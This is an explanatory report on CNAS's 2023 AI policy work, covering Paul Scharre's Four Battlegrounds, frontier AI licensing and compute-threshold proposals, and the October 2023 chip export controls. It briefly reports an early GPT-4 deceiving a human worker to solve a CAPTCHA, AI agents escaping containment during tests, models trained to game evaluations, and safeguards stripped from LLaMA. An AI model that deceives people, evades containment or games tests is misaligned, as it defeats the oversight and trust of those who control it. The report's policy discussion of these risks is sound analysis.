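# The Center for a New American Security's AI work in 2023: Four Battlegrounds, chip controls and frontier AI regulation

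## What was CNAS's AI program in 2023, and what did Four Battlegrounds argue?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a nonprofit think tank in Washington that studies national security and defense. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded it in 2007, and according to CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its people have often held posts at the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House. Its most prominent writer on artificial intelligence is Paul Scharre, who was vice president and director of studies in 2023. Scharre served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan and then, according to TIME, led the Defense Department group that drafted its policy on autonomy in weapons. Tim Fist wrote about chips and the regulation of AI developers, Caleb Withers about regulation, and Bill Drexel and Michael Depp about China and international agreements. Most of this work came from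 the Technology and National Security Program, which Vivek Chilukuri directs.

In August 2022 CNAS (2022) launched a multi-year project on AI safety and stability. Its researchers were to study how to prevent catastrophic AI failures, how the Defense Department could better check its own AI, and what "compute governance" could achieve. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centers. Compute governance means using control over those chips, or knowledge of where they are, to influence who can build powerful AI. The US government's main tool for this is export controls, which forbid companies to ship certain goods abroad without a government licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules, and since October 2022 they have covered the most advanced AI chips bound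 for China.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a program on the risks of advanced AI, paid for the project. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists its July 2022 grant for AI policy work as $5,149,398 over three years. CNAS's other donors have drawn criticism. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, counted 29 defense companies among them, and Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021) cites a CNAS paper that called for the military to buy more B-21 bombers but did not disclose that their maker, Northrop Grumman, was a leading donor. CNAS replied that it publishes its donor list and guards its independence. It says its policy is to keep full editorial control and take no institutional positions, so the views below belong to their authors. The watchdog's examples do not concern AI, but Amazon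 and Microsoft, which sell the cloud computing that some of the program's proposals would regulate, each gave at least $500,000 in the year to September 2024, according to CNAS's list.

Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* came out on 28 February 2023. He followed it on 4 April with *America Can Win the AI Race* (2023) in Foreign Affairs. On 18 April, his *To Stay Ahead on AI, the U.S. Needs to Work with China* (2023) warned against cutting all ties. In June he published an essay in Foreign Policy on the most capable AI models, and by 26 July CNAS's *Sharper* (2023) listed two policy papers on regulating such models. Scharre testified to Congress on 19 October, and Fist and Erich Grunewald published their working paper on chip smuggling on 24 October.

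### The four battlegrounds

Scharre begins with economic history. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, and that countries that adopted such technologies early came to dominate those that did not. His 2021 journal article *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, which anticipates parts of the book, reports that between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per head, while Russia's rose by 7 percent. In a March 2023 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, he conceded that it is still "a hypothesis" that AI will have effects on this scale.

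Modern AI systems learn from data, which is one of their technical inputs, along with hardware and algorithms. Scharre leaves algorithms off his list because nobody can easily keep them from a rival. He adds talent and institutions because a country needs both to put the technical inputs to use.

Scharre rejects the common view that China must win on data because it has more people and less privacy. He argues that the reach of companies matters instead, and Facebook and YouTube each had more than two billion users, against 1.2 billion for China's WeChat. Beijing also restricts what Chinese firms may collect, partly, he says, because the party wants no one else to have its powers of surveillance. Nor does data transfer well from one use to another. Pictures of Chinese faces, for example, do not help a system recognise other faces or fly a fighter aircraft. This last point weakens his first,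 because if data is so specific to its use, neither Facebook's user numbers nor China's population can show which country is ahead. The fair conclusion is that neither has a general lead.

Scharre sees the largest American advantage in compute. Developers train models like the one behind ChatGPT on thousands of graphics processing units, or GPUs, running for weeks. Taiwan makes 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips and the United States makes none, but the factories that make them depend on American technology. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together hold 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment, and one Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The US government used this position in 2020 to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips, which crippled its 5G business.

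Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that he supported the limits on chipmaking tools but had concerns about those on the chips themselves. China imports more than $400 billion of chips a year, and a ban covering the whole country gives foreign suppliers a reason to remove American technology from their products and gives Chinese data centers a reason to buy Chinese chips. Scharre preferred to keep commercial firms in China dependent on these imported chips while refusing sales for military use or human rights abuses. This approach works only if officials can tell commercial buyers from military ones, and people who worry about China's policy of "military-civil fusion" doubt that they can.

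The talent figures are more lopsided. China produces more of the researchers who publish at top AI conferences than any other country, but over half of its best undergraduates in the field go to the United States for graduate school, and more than 90 percent of those who earn a doctorate there stay. Beijing runs an estimated 200 recruitment programs to bring knowledge back to China. Scharre wants tighter screening against espionage, but he thinks cutting off Chinese students would be among the worst mistakes Washington could make. The United States has 330 million people to China's 1.4 billion, so it can outproduce China in talent only by recruiting from the world's eight billion. Scharre's figures cover people who have already come, and when his interviewer asked whether Chinese students might stop coming, he agreed that the threat was real.

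Four Battlegrounds argues that institutions matter most, because having a technology first has often counted for little. Americans invented the airplane but had no meaningful advantage in it by the Second World War. Britain had the same aircraft as the United States and Japan but fell behind in carrier aviation because of disputes within its military. Scharre considers the United States and China evenly matched on institutions, since both armed forces must bring in AI from commercial companies and both have set up offices to do it. His American examples are discouraging. One start-up, among the first to apply deep learning to radar images, had to make a compliance officer one of its first hires and eventually sold itself to General Dynamics, which could afford the compliance costs.

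The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, staged a simulated dogfight that shows what the department stands to lose by this. A program from Heron Systems, a small and little-known company, beat Lockheed Martin's in the final and then defeated a human pilot, who never scored a hit. It took head-on gunshots in the split second when two aircraft race toward each other, which is so dangerous that human pilots are not allowed to try it in training.

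### Why he denies that there is an arms race

Scharre writes about competition with China on nearly every front but rejects the phrase "AI arms race". One reason is that AI is not a weapon, a point John Nash cites from the book in *Land Power Library*, the Australian Army's review series. The 2021 article gives a second reason, based on military spending. It uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race as abnormal growth in two rivals' military spending at the same time. Such growth exceeds 10 percent a year and sometimes reaches 20 to 25 percent, compared with a normal rate of 4 to 5 percent. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget of over $700 billion.

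The conclusion would hold even if the estimate were badly wrong, because raising the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 percent would take another $35 billion a year, seven times the total AI figure. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and spoke of an "adoption competition".

He sees the competition as a security dilemma, in which one state's effort to protect itself makes others less safe and pushes them to respond. His main example is speed. If one military automates its decisions to react faster, its rivals must automate too, and all of them may end up with less control over how a war escalates or stops. Stock markets have already had "flash crashes", when trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could intervene. Regulators now halt trading when prices move too quickly, but there is no regulator to do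 this in a war.

The other danger Scharre describes is a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which militaries field systems before testing them properly. AI makes this worse because it fails in ways people do not expect. His best-known example comes from a DARPA program manager. Engineers spent a week training a system to detect approaching people, using video of Marines walking around, and then told the Marines to reach it undetected from 300 meters away. All of them succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, one shuffled along under a cardboard box, and one covered himself in branches from a fir tree.

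Scharre uses the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, to show what haste does to an ordinary weapons program. The Osprey crashed four times in development, killing 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later brought down an aircraft with 19 people aboard. Slow bureaucracies can rush too, as the F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment but entered production before its first test flight. Both cases are analogies, since neither aircraft was an AI system and rivalry with another state did not cause either failure. They do show that the Pentagon will cut tests to meet a deadline, and Scharre argues that fear of China would create more such deadlines. Lawfare has since quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that in military AI "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a greater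 risk than "imperfect alignment".

He said in WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) that he meant the book as a "blueprint" for keeping the American lead. Since the country cannot compete on everything, he would concentrate on hardware and talent: more skilled immigration, leading-edge chip factories at home, and continued control of the choke points in the supply chain. He wanted the Pentagon to make itself easier for start-ups to work with and to keep people in control of combat operations. He also wanted it to invest in testing and let other governments see enough of that testing to encourage them to do the same. Officials, in his view, should stop talking of an arms race because the talk itself tempts rivals to cut corners.

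### What the reviewers made of it

Military reviewers liked the book. Nash praised Scharre for describing trends without claiming to forecast the next war. In *Book Review*, for the US Army War College, Bunker (2023) called the book "fascinating and important". Levenson (2024), in *A Review of Four Battlegrounds, Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, thought it a good introduction that would frustrate professionals because it raises many questions but explores few of them fully.

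The sharpest criticism came from the online forum LessWrong, where many readers expect AI to surpass people soon. The reviewer, in *Book review*, called the book thoughtful and competent but also the most frustrating of its kind, and first objected to the title because data, compute, talent and institutions are resources, not battlegrounds. Scharre partly concedes this when he tells the Council on Foreign Relations that data and computing hardware are "technical inputs". "Battleground" does fit talent and compute, since China loses a researcher who settles in California and a government can deny a rival chips. It fits data and institutions poorly. Damaging China's procurement system, for example, would not give the United States a working one.

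A reviewer's more serious complaint, that Scharre never extends AI's recent progress to imagine machines doing jobs they cannot yet do, is not quite right. In *Hyperwar*, a chapter that Big Think excerpted, Scharre describes AI systems directing thousands of drones while human commanders set goals and watch, and he warns that wars might slip out of human control. But he puts this "decades away, if at all", and the reviewer has the stronger case on the pace of progress. Scharre also assures readers that "we needn't fear robots rising up", or at least not anytime soon. CNAS's page for *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) now links to a report by Ben Hayum, also of CNAS, that opens with disclosures by four leading developers in summer 2026 that their AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. These escapes were far from an uprising, but they were failures to control the AI itself,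 whereas the book attributes today's dangers to malicious or careless people.

The reviewer also accused Scharre of steering the country toward war, because about a quarter of the book catalogues Chinese repression. A reader might find that emphasis excessive, but Scharre's own writing does not support the charge. In his TIME essay he calls full decoupling "a weak strategy" and argues for working with China where America gains more, and in the 2021 article he calls for talks and confidence-building measures with Beijing. He included the chapters on surveillance because he believes that whoever leads in AI will have the most say over how governments use it. Half of the world's one billion surveillance cameras are in China, and eighty countries have bought Chinese policing technology.

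Divya Siddarth (2023), in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, criticized a weaker part of Scharre's argument. She observed that he avoids the term "arms race" while describing a "race" to lead in AI and write the rules of the century, and that dropping the label changes little. His distinction is sound when applied to budgets, but it is hard to see what it achieves as a message to Beijing, and Scharre himself says that messages matter. Siddarth added that he calls on democracies to "advance a positive agenda for AI governance" but does not supply one, and that he says little about the few companies that own the leading models, the workers whom AI displaces, or how citizens might have a say.

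Timing explains part of that gap. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, too late for a book due in February to cover the rush of investment into large models or the public argument about their risks. Scharre took up these subjects in the following months. In March he told Scott and Iyengar (2023), in *What the ChatGPT Moment Means for U.S.-China Tech Competition*, that Chinese companies would struggle to build chatbots that did not offend the censors, and that Beijing could use the same technology to mass-produce propaganda. In April he argued that the shift to models needing ever more compute strengthened America's position, since hardware was its greatest advantage. His June essay discussed the power these models were giving to a few large companies.

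### Replicator

In October 2023 Scharre applied the argument about institutions to the Pentagon's Replicator initiative in his testimony, CNAS's *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023), which did not deal with chips or frontier AI models. Replicator aimed to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning drones and other uncrewed craft cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. Major defense programs, by comparison, take an average of 11 years from their start to initial operational capability.

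Scharre called the effort necessary because American ships and aircraft had grown so expensive over the decades that the military could afford too few of them for a war with China in the western Pacific. He cited an estimate that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month, which it could replace because they were cheap commercial models. Russia's Orlan-10 drone cost about $100,000, so little that Ukrainian defenders did not use scarce missiles to shoot it down.

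He expected the Pentagon's own habits to cause trouble. Its acquisition system tends to add requirements and make each craft more survivable, which makes cheap drones expensive. The Pentagon's successes in buying commercial technology quickly had mostly been small. The one large purchase he described, a $10 billion cloud computing contract called JEDI, spent three and a half years in protests and lawsuits before the department scrapped it. The military had moved fast on armored vehicles and defenses against roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, but only because the Secretary of Defense stepped in personally each time. Replicator would need the same high-level attention, and support from Congress.

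In his testimony, Scharre worried about delay. He said that even if the department met its target, the systems would arrive in 2025 at the earliest, and that the department should have begun a decade before. He did not mention testing, although these autonomous weapons were on a compressed schedule and much of his 2021 article was about how such schedules affect safety.

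## How did CNAS researchers propose to regulate frontier AI?

In *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming* (Foreign Policy, June 2023), Scharre asked who would control the largest AI models. He argued that until recently AI had spread freely, because anyone could download an open-source model. The newest models need so much computing hardware that only large technology companies can afford to train them, which concentrates power in those companies. AI might stay in a few hands, as nuclear weapons have, or spread as widely as smartphones. He added that nobody knew how to make the most advanced models reliably safe.

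Looking back on the essay in the same magazine, Iyengar (2023) took its message to be that governments had to get involved. The high cost of building frontier AI concentrates power, but it also makes regulation practical, because officials can find a few firms with thousands of scarce chips far more easily than they can find everyone with a laptop. Scharre (2024) later argued in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* that governments can control access to the chips that the most advanced models need.

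### What "frontier AI" means

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, had 24 authors, including Tim Fist, staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Scharre's critic Divya Siddarth. Authors did not have to endorse every claim, so the paper is only a rough guide to Fist's own views.

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The researchers did not think any general model of mid-2023 had reached this level, but they wanted regulators to assume the next generation might.

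They give three reasons why these models need rules of their own. New capabilities can appear without warning, during training or after release. Safeguards on a released model can fail because users keep finding ways around them. Models also spread quickly. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it on several public websites.

Some researchers doubt that capabilities appear suddenly. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued in 2023 that the apparent jumps come from scoring, because all-or-nothing marks hide steady improvement until the model gets the whole answer right. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, and that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure would predict the jump. This is a good reply for regulators, because they must decide before training whether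 a model needs oversight, and an explanation found afterwards is little help with that.

### The advice to the White House

In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for ideas on national AI priorities. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) replied on 20 July in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*. Their proposals cover AI models from the data center where a developer trains them to the harm they might do after release.

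The CNAS researchers named scientific research that could also help make weapons, cyber operations, and deception as three areas in which future models could threaten national security. For scientific research, they cited a case in which other researchers had inverted MegaSyn, an AI tool for discovering medicines, to search for molecules that harm the nervous system. It found tens of thousands, including known chemical weapons. Their cyber examples included BlackMamba, a program that records what people type and requests new code from ChatGPT each time it runs, so security software has no fixed pattern to recognise. For deception, they cited a test in which an early version of GPT-4 pretended to be a person with poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out.

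MegaSyn is a weak argument for Anderljung and colleagues' plan because it is a narrow tool, and they expressly leave such tools to other, more targeted laws. The ChatGPT and GPT-4 cases support the plan better, although they were early signs of dangerous abilities and not yet instances of severe harm.

Fist and colleagues wanted safeguards to begin before a model exists, because a finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. The government would set a threshold for frontier models and track the data centers able to train one efficiently. Operators of those data centers would have to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and follow a know-your-customer rule, identifying and checking customers who rent very large amounts of compute. A January 2021 executive order had already provided for such checks to keep hackers off American cloud services. Fist and colleagues called their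 version less ambitious because it would affect far less than 1 percent of cloud users.

Developers would assess a model's risks before training it and again before releasing it. The second assessment would include test results and the developer's reasons for thinking the release safe. It would also cover what existing public systems can do, since another model with the same abilities may add little risk. Because companies have a conflict of interest in judging their own products, outside evaluators would test the models too. These evaluators would need deep access, possibly including the ability to fine-tune a model (train it further on new data). Their pay could not depend on the result. A developer might train a model to do well on the tests, deliberately or by accident, so Fist and colleagues suggested keeping some tests secret and placing unique marker text in test documents so that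 developers can filter them out of the training data.

The researchers preferred that companies release a model through a website or a programming interface, starting with small groups of trusted users. The company can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. People who download a model can remove its safeguards. Users had done this to LLaMA with a method that can cost as little as a few hundred dollars. Fist and colleagues confirmed that the altered models would produce ideas for terrorist attacks.

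Congress would create a regulator to enforce minimum standards. The case for a new body is that agencies responsible for single industries would otherwise all examine the same general-purpose models. The regulator would license the release of frontier models and, ideally, their development. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of compute would first have to show that it met safety standards, including risk assessments and outside testing. Fist and colleagues wanted licensing to cover development because a model can leak before its release, and because a company can use a model, for example to design products, without ever releasing it.

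They also asked Congress to consider whether liability law suits these systems, since there is not yet an agreed standard of reasonable care in building them. One option was strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody proves carelessness. Another was an industry-funded compensation fund. The government could also make good practice a condition of its contracts with AI and cloud companies, a middle way between voluntary and compulsory rules that did not depend on a new regulator.

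Researchers who studied compute agreed on much of this. *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence (Response to the OSTP Request for Information)*, from GovAI, the institute where Markus Anderljung works, recommended customer checks and mandatory reporting of large training runs. It was more cautious about licences, saying only that frontier models might require them in the future.

### Where to draw the line

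A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. It is attractive because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before starting it, whereas nobody can reliably predict which dangerous capabilities will result. Fist and colleagues wrote in a footnote that a threshold of around 10^27 bit operations would capture the next generation of models, costing about $100 million each.

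They borrowed this unit from the export controls, in which BIS multiplies the number of operations by the bit length of the numbers involved. Developers commonly trained large models with 16-bit numbers, so the footnote's threshold corresponds to 10^27 ÷ 16, or 6.25 × 10^25 operations. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of bit length. For 16-bit training, the CNAS threshold was therefore stricter, at five-eighths of Biden's.

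The order reverses with 8-bit numbers, because 10^27 bit operations then allow 1.25 × 10^26 operations, a quarter more than Biden's threshold. Counting in bits makes sense if operations on shorter numbers are less useful for training, but a developer who learns to train equally well with them can do more useful computation without crossing the threshold. The price is also approximate. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of 10^26 operations at nearly or more than $100 million in compute alone, about the same price for 60 percent more computation.

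Fist and colleagues would also have officials watch data centers able to reach the same threshold within a certain time or budget. To complete 6.25 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, for example, a data center would have to sustain about 8 × 10^18 operations a second. For cloud customers, they suggested a separate limit on the speed of the chips a provider makes available, since the provider knows that speed when the rental starts.

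Any fixed computing threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can get the same capabilities from less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, well below Biden's threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggest using a formula to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. Fist and colleagues instead expected the licensing threshold to rise slowly as AI and its safeguards advance, to avoid burdening smaller companies.

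### A registry first

The disagreement comes from two meanings of "frontier". Researchers discussed them that summer in workshops organised by CNAS and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The participants included supporters and sceptics of regulation, and staff of Microsoft and OpenAI gave technical advice. Fist and Helen Toner of CSET, who then sat on OpenAI's board, published their own conclusions on 26 October as *Regulating the AI Frontier*.

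Toner and Fist distinguish models at the cutting edge from models above a fixed level of risk. A compute threshold meant to capture the cutting edge would have to rise as leading developers use more compute, while one meant to capture a fixed level of risk would have to fall as algorithms improve. They consider the cutting edge the more workable target, since the purpose would be to help governments understand what new models can do. The drawback is that a dangerous model would no longer be covered once better ones overtake it, just as it becomes cheap enough for many more people to build. Toner and Fist accept that governments will probably have to manage such models too, perhaps under other laws.

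Their first step would be a registry of large models, an idea they took from a Carnegie Endowment commentary. Nobody could legally sell, buy or use a covered model unless its developer had registered it. The developer would tell the regulator how much compute the model took, what data went into it, how it performed in tests for dangerous capabilities, and how the company managed risk and security. The regulator would decide what to publish. Running the registry would give the government a small body of experts, which it could enlarge later.

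Toner and Fist considered most other duties premature. Experts had not agreed on which tests the law could require, agencies lacked staff who understood the technology, and heavy rules might push developers to build systems that fell outside them. Toner and Fist proposed that developers first report the tests they already run, and that regulators turn these into requirements over time. Rules to prevent model theft were closer to ready, because other parts of the software industry already had suitable security standards. Data center operators would have light duties, such as checking very large customers and asking them to declare how they planned to use the compute.

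Of these proposals, licensing lost the most support. In July Fist had written with Depp and Withers that a federal body "should license the deployment of frontier AI". In October he and Toner included licences for training among the ideas that would be difficult to implement at that time. They also listed measures that might become valuable later, such as outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, but did not mention licences there.

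Fist had not necessarily changed his mind. In July, he and his colleagues had described what Congress should build, without giving a date, and their licences depended on safety standards that did not yet exist. In October, he and Toner asked what a government could do immediately, and they left room for a fuller system "if warranted". The white paper that Fist signed in July had already included a warning that licensing the models of the day could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. The order of priorities clearly changed, but only for Fist, since Depp and Withers did not write the October article.

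### Objections and replies

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) attacked the white paper four days after CNAS listed it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, was one of the people Anderljung and colleagues had thanked for feedback. He argued that no one can make a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, any more than they can make such a computer or pen. In his view, the only way to guarantee safety is to give the public a restricted service instead of the model itself, which leaves the few people with full access far more powerful than everyone else. He also argued that a board that decided who could build such models would be an obvious target for regulatory capture, in which companies bend a regulator to their own interests.

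Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge both dangers. They propose independent experts, a waiting period before regulators can work for the companies they oversaw, subsidies for smaller developers, and a clear exemption for models below a threshold such as 10^26 operations. Withers, writing in The Hill (2023), added that some concentration at the frontier would occur even under light regulation. He was right that a $100 million training run excludes most firms with or without a licence. But a licence adds a second barrier, which established companies can lobby to raise, and several signatories of the white paper worked for companies that would have been among the first to hold one. Self-regulation by these companies has problems too, and in a later Lawfare article, signatories of the paper cited the turmoil on OpenAI's board as evidence.

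Howard would regulate uses instead. People who did harm with a model would be liable, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. He argues that open models would let many more experts find and counter threats. Anderljung and colleagues agree that open release can be "an important public good", but they would delay it for potentially dangerous models, as security researchers delay announcing a software flaw until the company has a fix. Which approach is better depends on whether society can repair a mistake. Liability works against a company that has assets and can be found, but it does little against a terrorist group that has downloaded a model, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

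He also makes the oversimplified claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies use new models internally while still testing them. Rules about customers' uses also would not have covered the tests in which four developers' AI agents escaped containment.

Howard also objects that no government can enforce limits on compute. Volunteers could train a model together over the internet on the graphics chips in their gaming computers, he argues, so real enforcement would require surveillance of everyone's machines. He cites Folding@home and SETI@home as precedents for volunteering on this scale, but those projects split their work into pieces that separate computers could finish alone. Toner and Fist note that developers of frontier models have used tightly connected chips in large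 data centers. Because they were unsure how far developers could move to scattered or weaker chips if given a strong reason, they wanted the duties on data centers kept light.

Developers might also game the threshold. Toner and Fist compare it to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones. An AI company could likewise count its computation creatively. It could also release a model just below the threshold for someone else to train further. To address this, Anderljung and colleagues suggest minimal rules for open models at a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. Toner and Fist would add other tests, such as a model's scores, cost or number of users, and let the regulator update them. Each addition closes a loophole but gives up some of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

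### An international agency

All these proposals were for American law, but some industry leaders hoped for a global body modelled on nuclear arms control. In *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (Foreign Policy, 2023), Bill Drexel and Michael Depp wrote that, given the history of nuclear agreements, it was "likely a pipe dream" that governments could create one fast enough. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had just pitched the idea to Biden and hoped to host the institution.

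Drexel and Depp are among the critics of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to an article from CIRSD, a foreign policy institute. The article also credits nuclear diplomacy with decades of effective governance. Both views can be correct. The nuclear agency opened in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs, and a similar delay would be very long for AI. Drexel and Depp's doubt is a reason to begin with national rules, as Anderljung and colleagues also suggest, but it does not show that an international AI agency would fail once it existed.

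### The law in late 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended its reporting duty. California still uses the figure of 10^26 operations in a law on frontier developers that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 relies on classified benchmarking for what it calls "covered frontier models". A policy proposal in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises the order for letting the same authority set the standards and verify them, with no outside check. Fist and colleagues had wanted independent evaluators for a similar reason.

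Customer checks have advanced furthest through export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips. BIS did not then treat cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). In November, BIS (2026) issued its own rule. Since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a licence if they go into data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies based, or with parent companies, in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators must therefore find out who their large customers are and who owns them. Because the rule depends on where a customer is based rather than what it trains, it does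 not restrict an American company developing a dangerous model.

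## What did the October 2023 chip controls change, and how did CNAS authors judge them?

The rules on renting American chips grew out of older ones on buying them. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first broad controls on AI chips bound for China, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and if its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers was at least 4,800. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. BIS would normally refuse the licence.

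The data-exchange limit existed because the chips that train a large model constantly pass results to one another, so slow links delay training. But a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, so a chip with slower links could be exported to China without one, however fast it calculated.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made use of this. Its A100 exceeded the limits, so it sold China the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations*. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023) reports that the A800 became a top seller there. Nvidia also sold the H800, a slightly modified version of its newer H100, for nearly seven months before the government blocked it. IFP's *The H20 Problem* adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its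 V3 and R1 models largely on the H800 and the H20, a later chip for China.

### The update of 17 October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as those it had restricted. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange limit and introduced two measures. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is close to the old measure of speed. It multiplies operations per second (in trillions) by bit length, counting each multiply-and-add step as two operations, and takes the chip's highest result. The second, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors.

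BIS added a density limit to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into a system as powerful as one built from restricted chips. Lowering the speed limit to 1,600 could also have done this, but CSET points out that it would have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-center chips, which the government did not want to control. Density separates old chips from new ones because newer designs do more calculation per square millimetre.

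For chips that a company designs or markets for data centers, the thresholds are:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Full licence |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Lighter path |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Lighter path |
| Anything else | | None under this rule |

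On the lighter path, a seller notifies BIS before shipping, and BIS has 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead without a full licence. Chips that are not for data centers never need a full licence. The lighter path applies to them at a TPP of 4,800 or more, and below that the rule does not cover them. CSET lists Nvidia's H100 as needing a full licence and puts the RTX 4090, a gaming chip, on the lighter path.

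In CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), researchers told BIS that the problem of distinguishing data-center chips from gaming chips was "to some extent intractable". They noted that training a leading general-purpose model takes thousands or tens of thousands of controlled chips, while training a specialised model to recognise images or steer a robot takes tens or hundreds. Developers can also train specialised models fairly cheaply on gaming chips. BIS had named target recognition and autonomous combat systems among its concerns, so its rule was poorly suited to part of its purpose. The researchers asked for an explicit strategy to align the controls on chips, cloud computing and models.

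The update also covered more countries and buyers. The 2022 rule applied to China and Macau, and BIS added 43 countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, partly because it feared chips would reach China through them. The update also applied to companies headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they bought chips. CSET expected BIS to approve most sales of H100s to a French company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia but to refuse the same chips to Alibaba's subsidiary there. BIS would review a sale to Tencent's subsidiary in Germany case by case.

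### Fist's warning about silicon area

CNAS (2023) published reactions from seven of its researchers on the day of the update. Tim Fist thought the density measure was reasonable but saw a way around it. The formula includes the area of all the logic on a chip, not just the parts that do AI calculations, so a designer could lower the density by adding unneeded silicon.

Enlarging a chip to lower its performance density is a practical way to escape control only for chips with less than half the speed that triggers a full licence. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,000 moves from the full-licence band to the lighter path once its area exceeds 4,000 ÷ 5.92, or about 676 square millimetres. To escape control altogether, it would need a density below 1.6 and therefore an area above 2,500 square millimetres, about three times that of the H20, which is already a very large chip. A chip with a TPP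 just under 2,400 needs only a density below 3.2, which it reaches at about 750 square millimetres, an area that fits on a single chip.

Nvidia designed the H20, L20 and L2 for China to come almost exactly to those limits, "perfectly straddling the line" on speed and density, in the words of SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2,368. Its density is 2.9, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed*, so its area must be about 820 square millimetres. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.13, about 2 percent under the density limit. The L2's TPP of 1,544 is too low for the rule to cover it at any density.

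Nvidia made the H20 by switching off much of its existing Hopper design, so it did not have to add silicon. Only 78 of the design's 144 core blocks work, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*, but the idle ones still count toward the area. If BIS counted only the working share of the chip, the area would be about 440 square millimetres and the density about 5.4, which would put the H20 on the lighter path. The estimate is rough because parts other than the core blocks also take up space, but it supports Fist's point that unused silicon can take a chip outside the rule.

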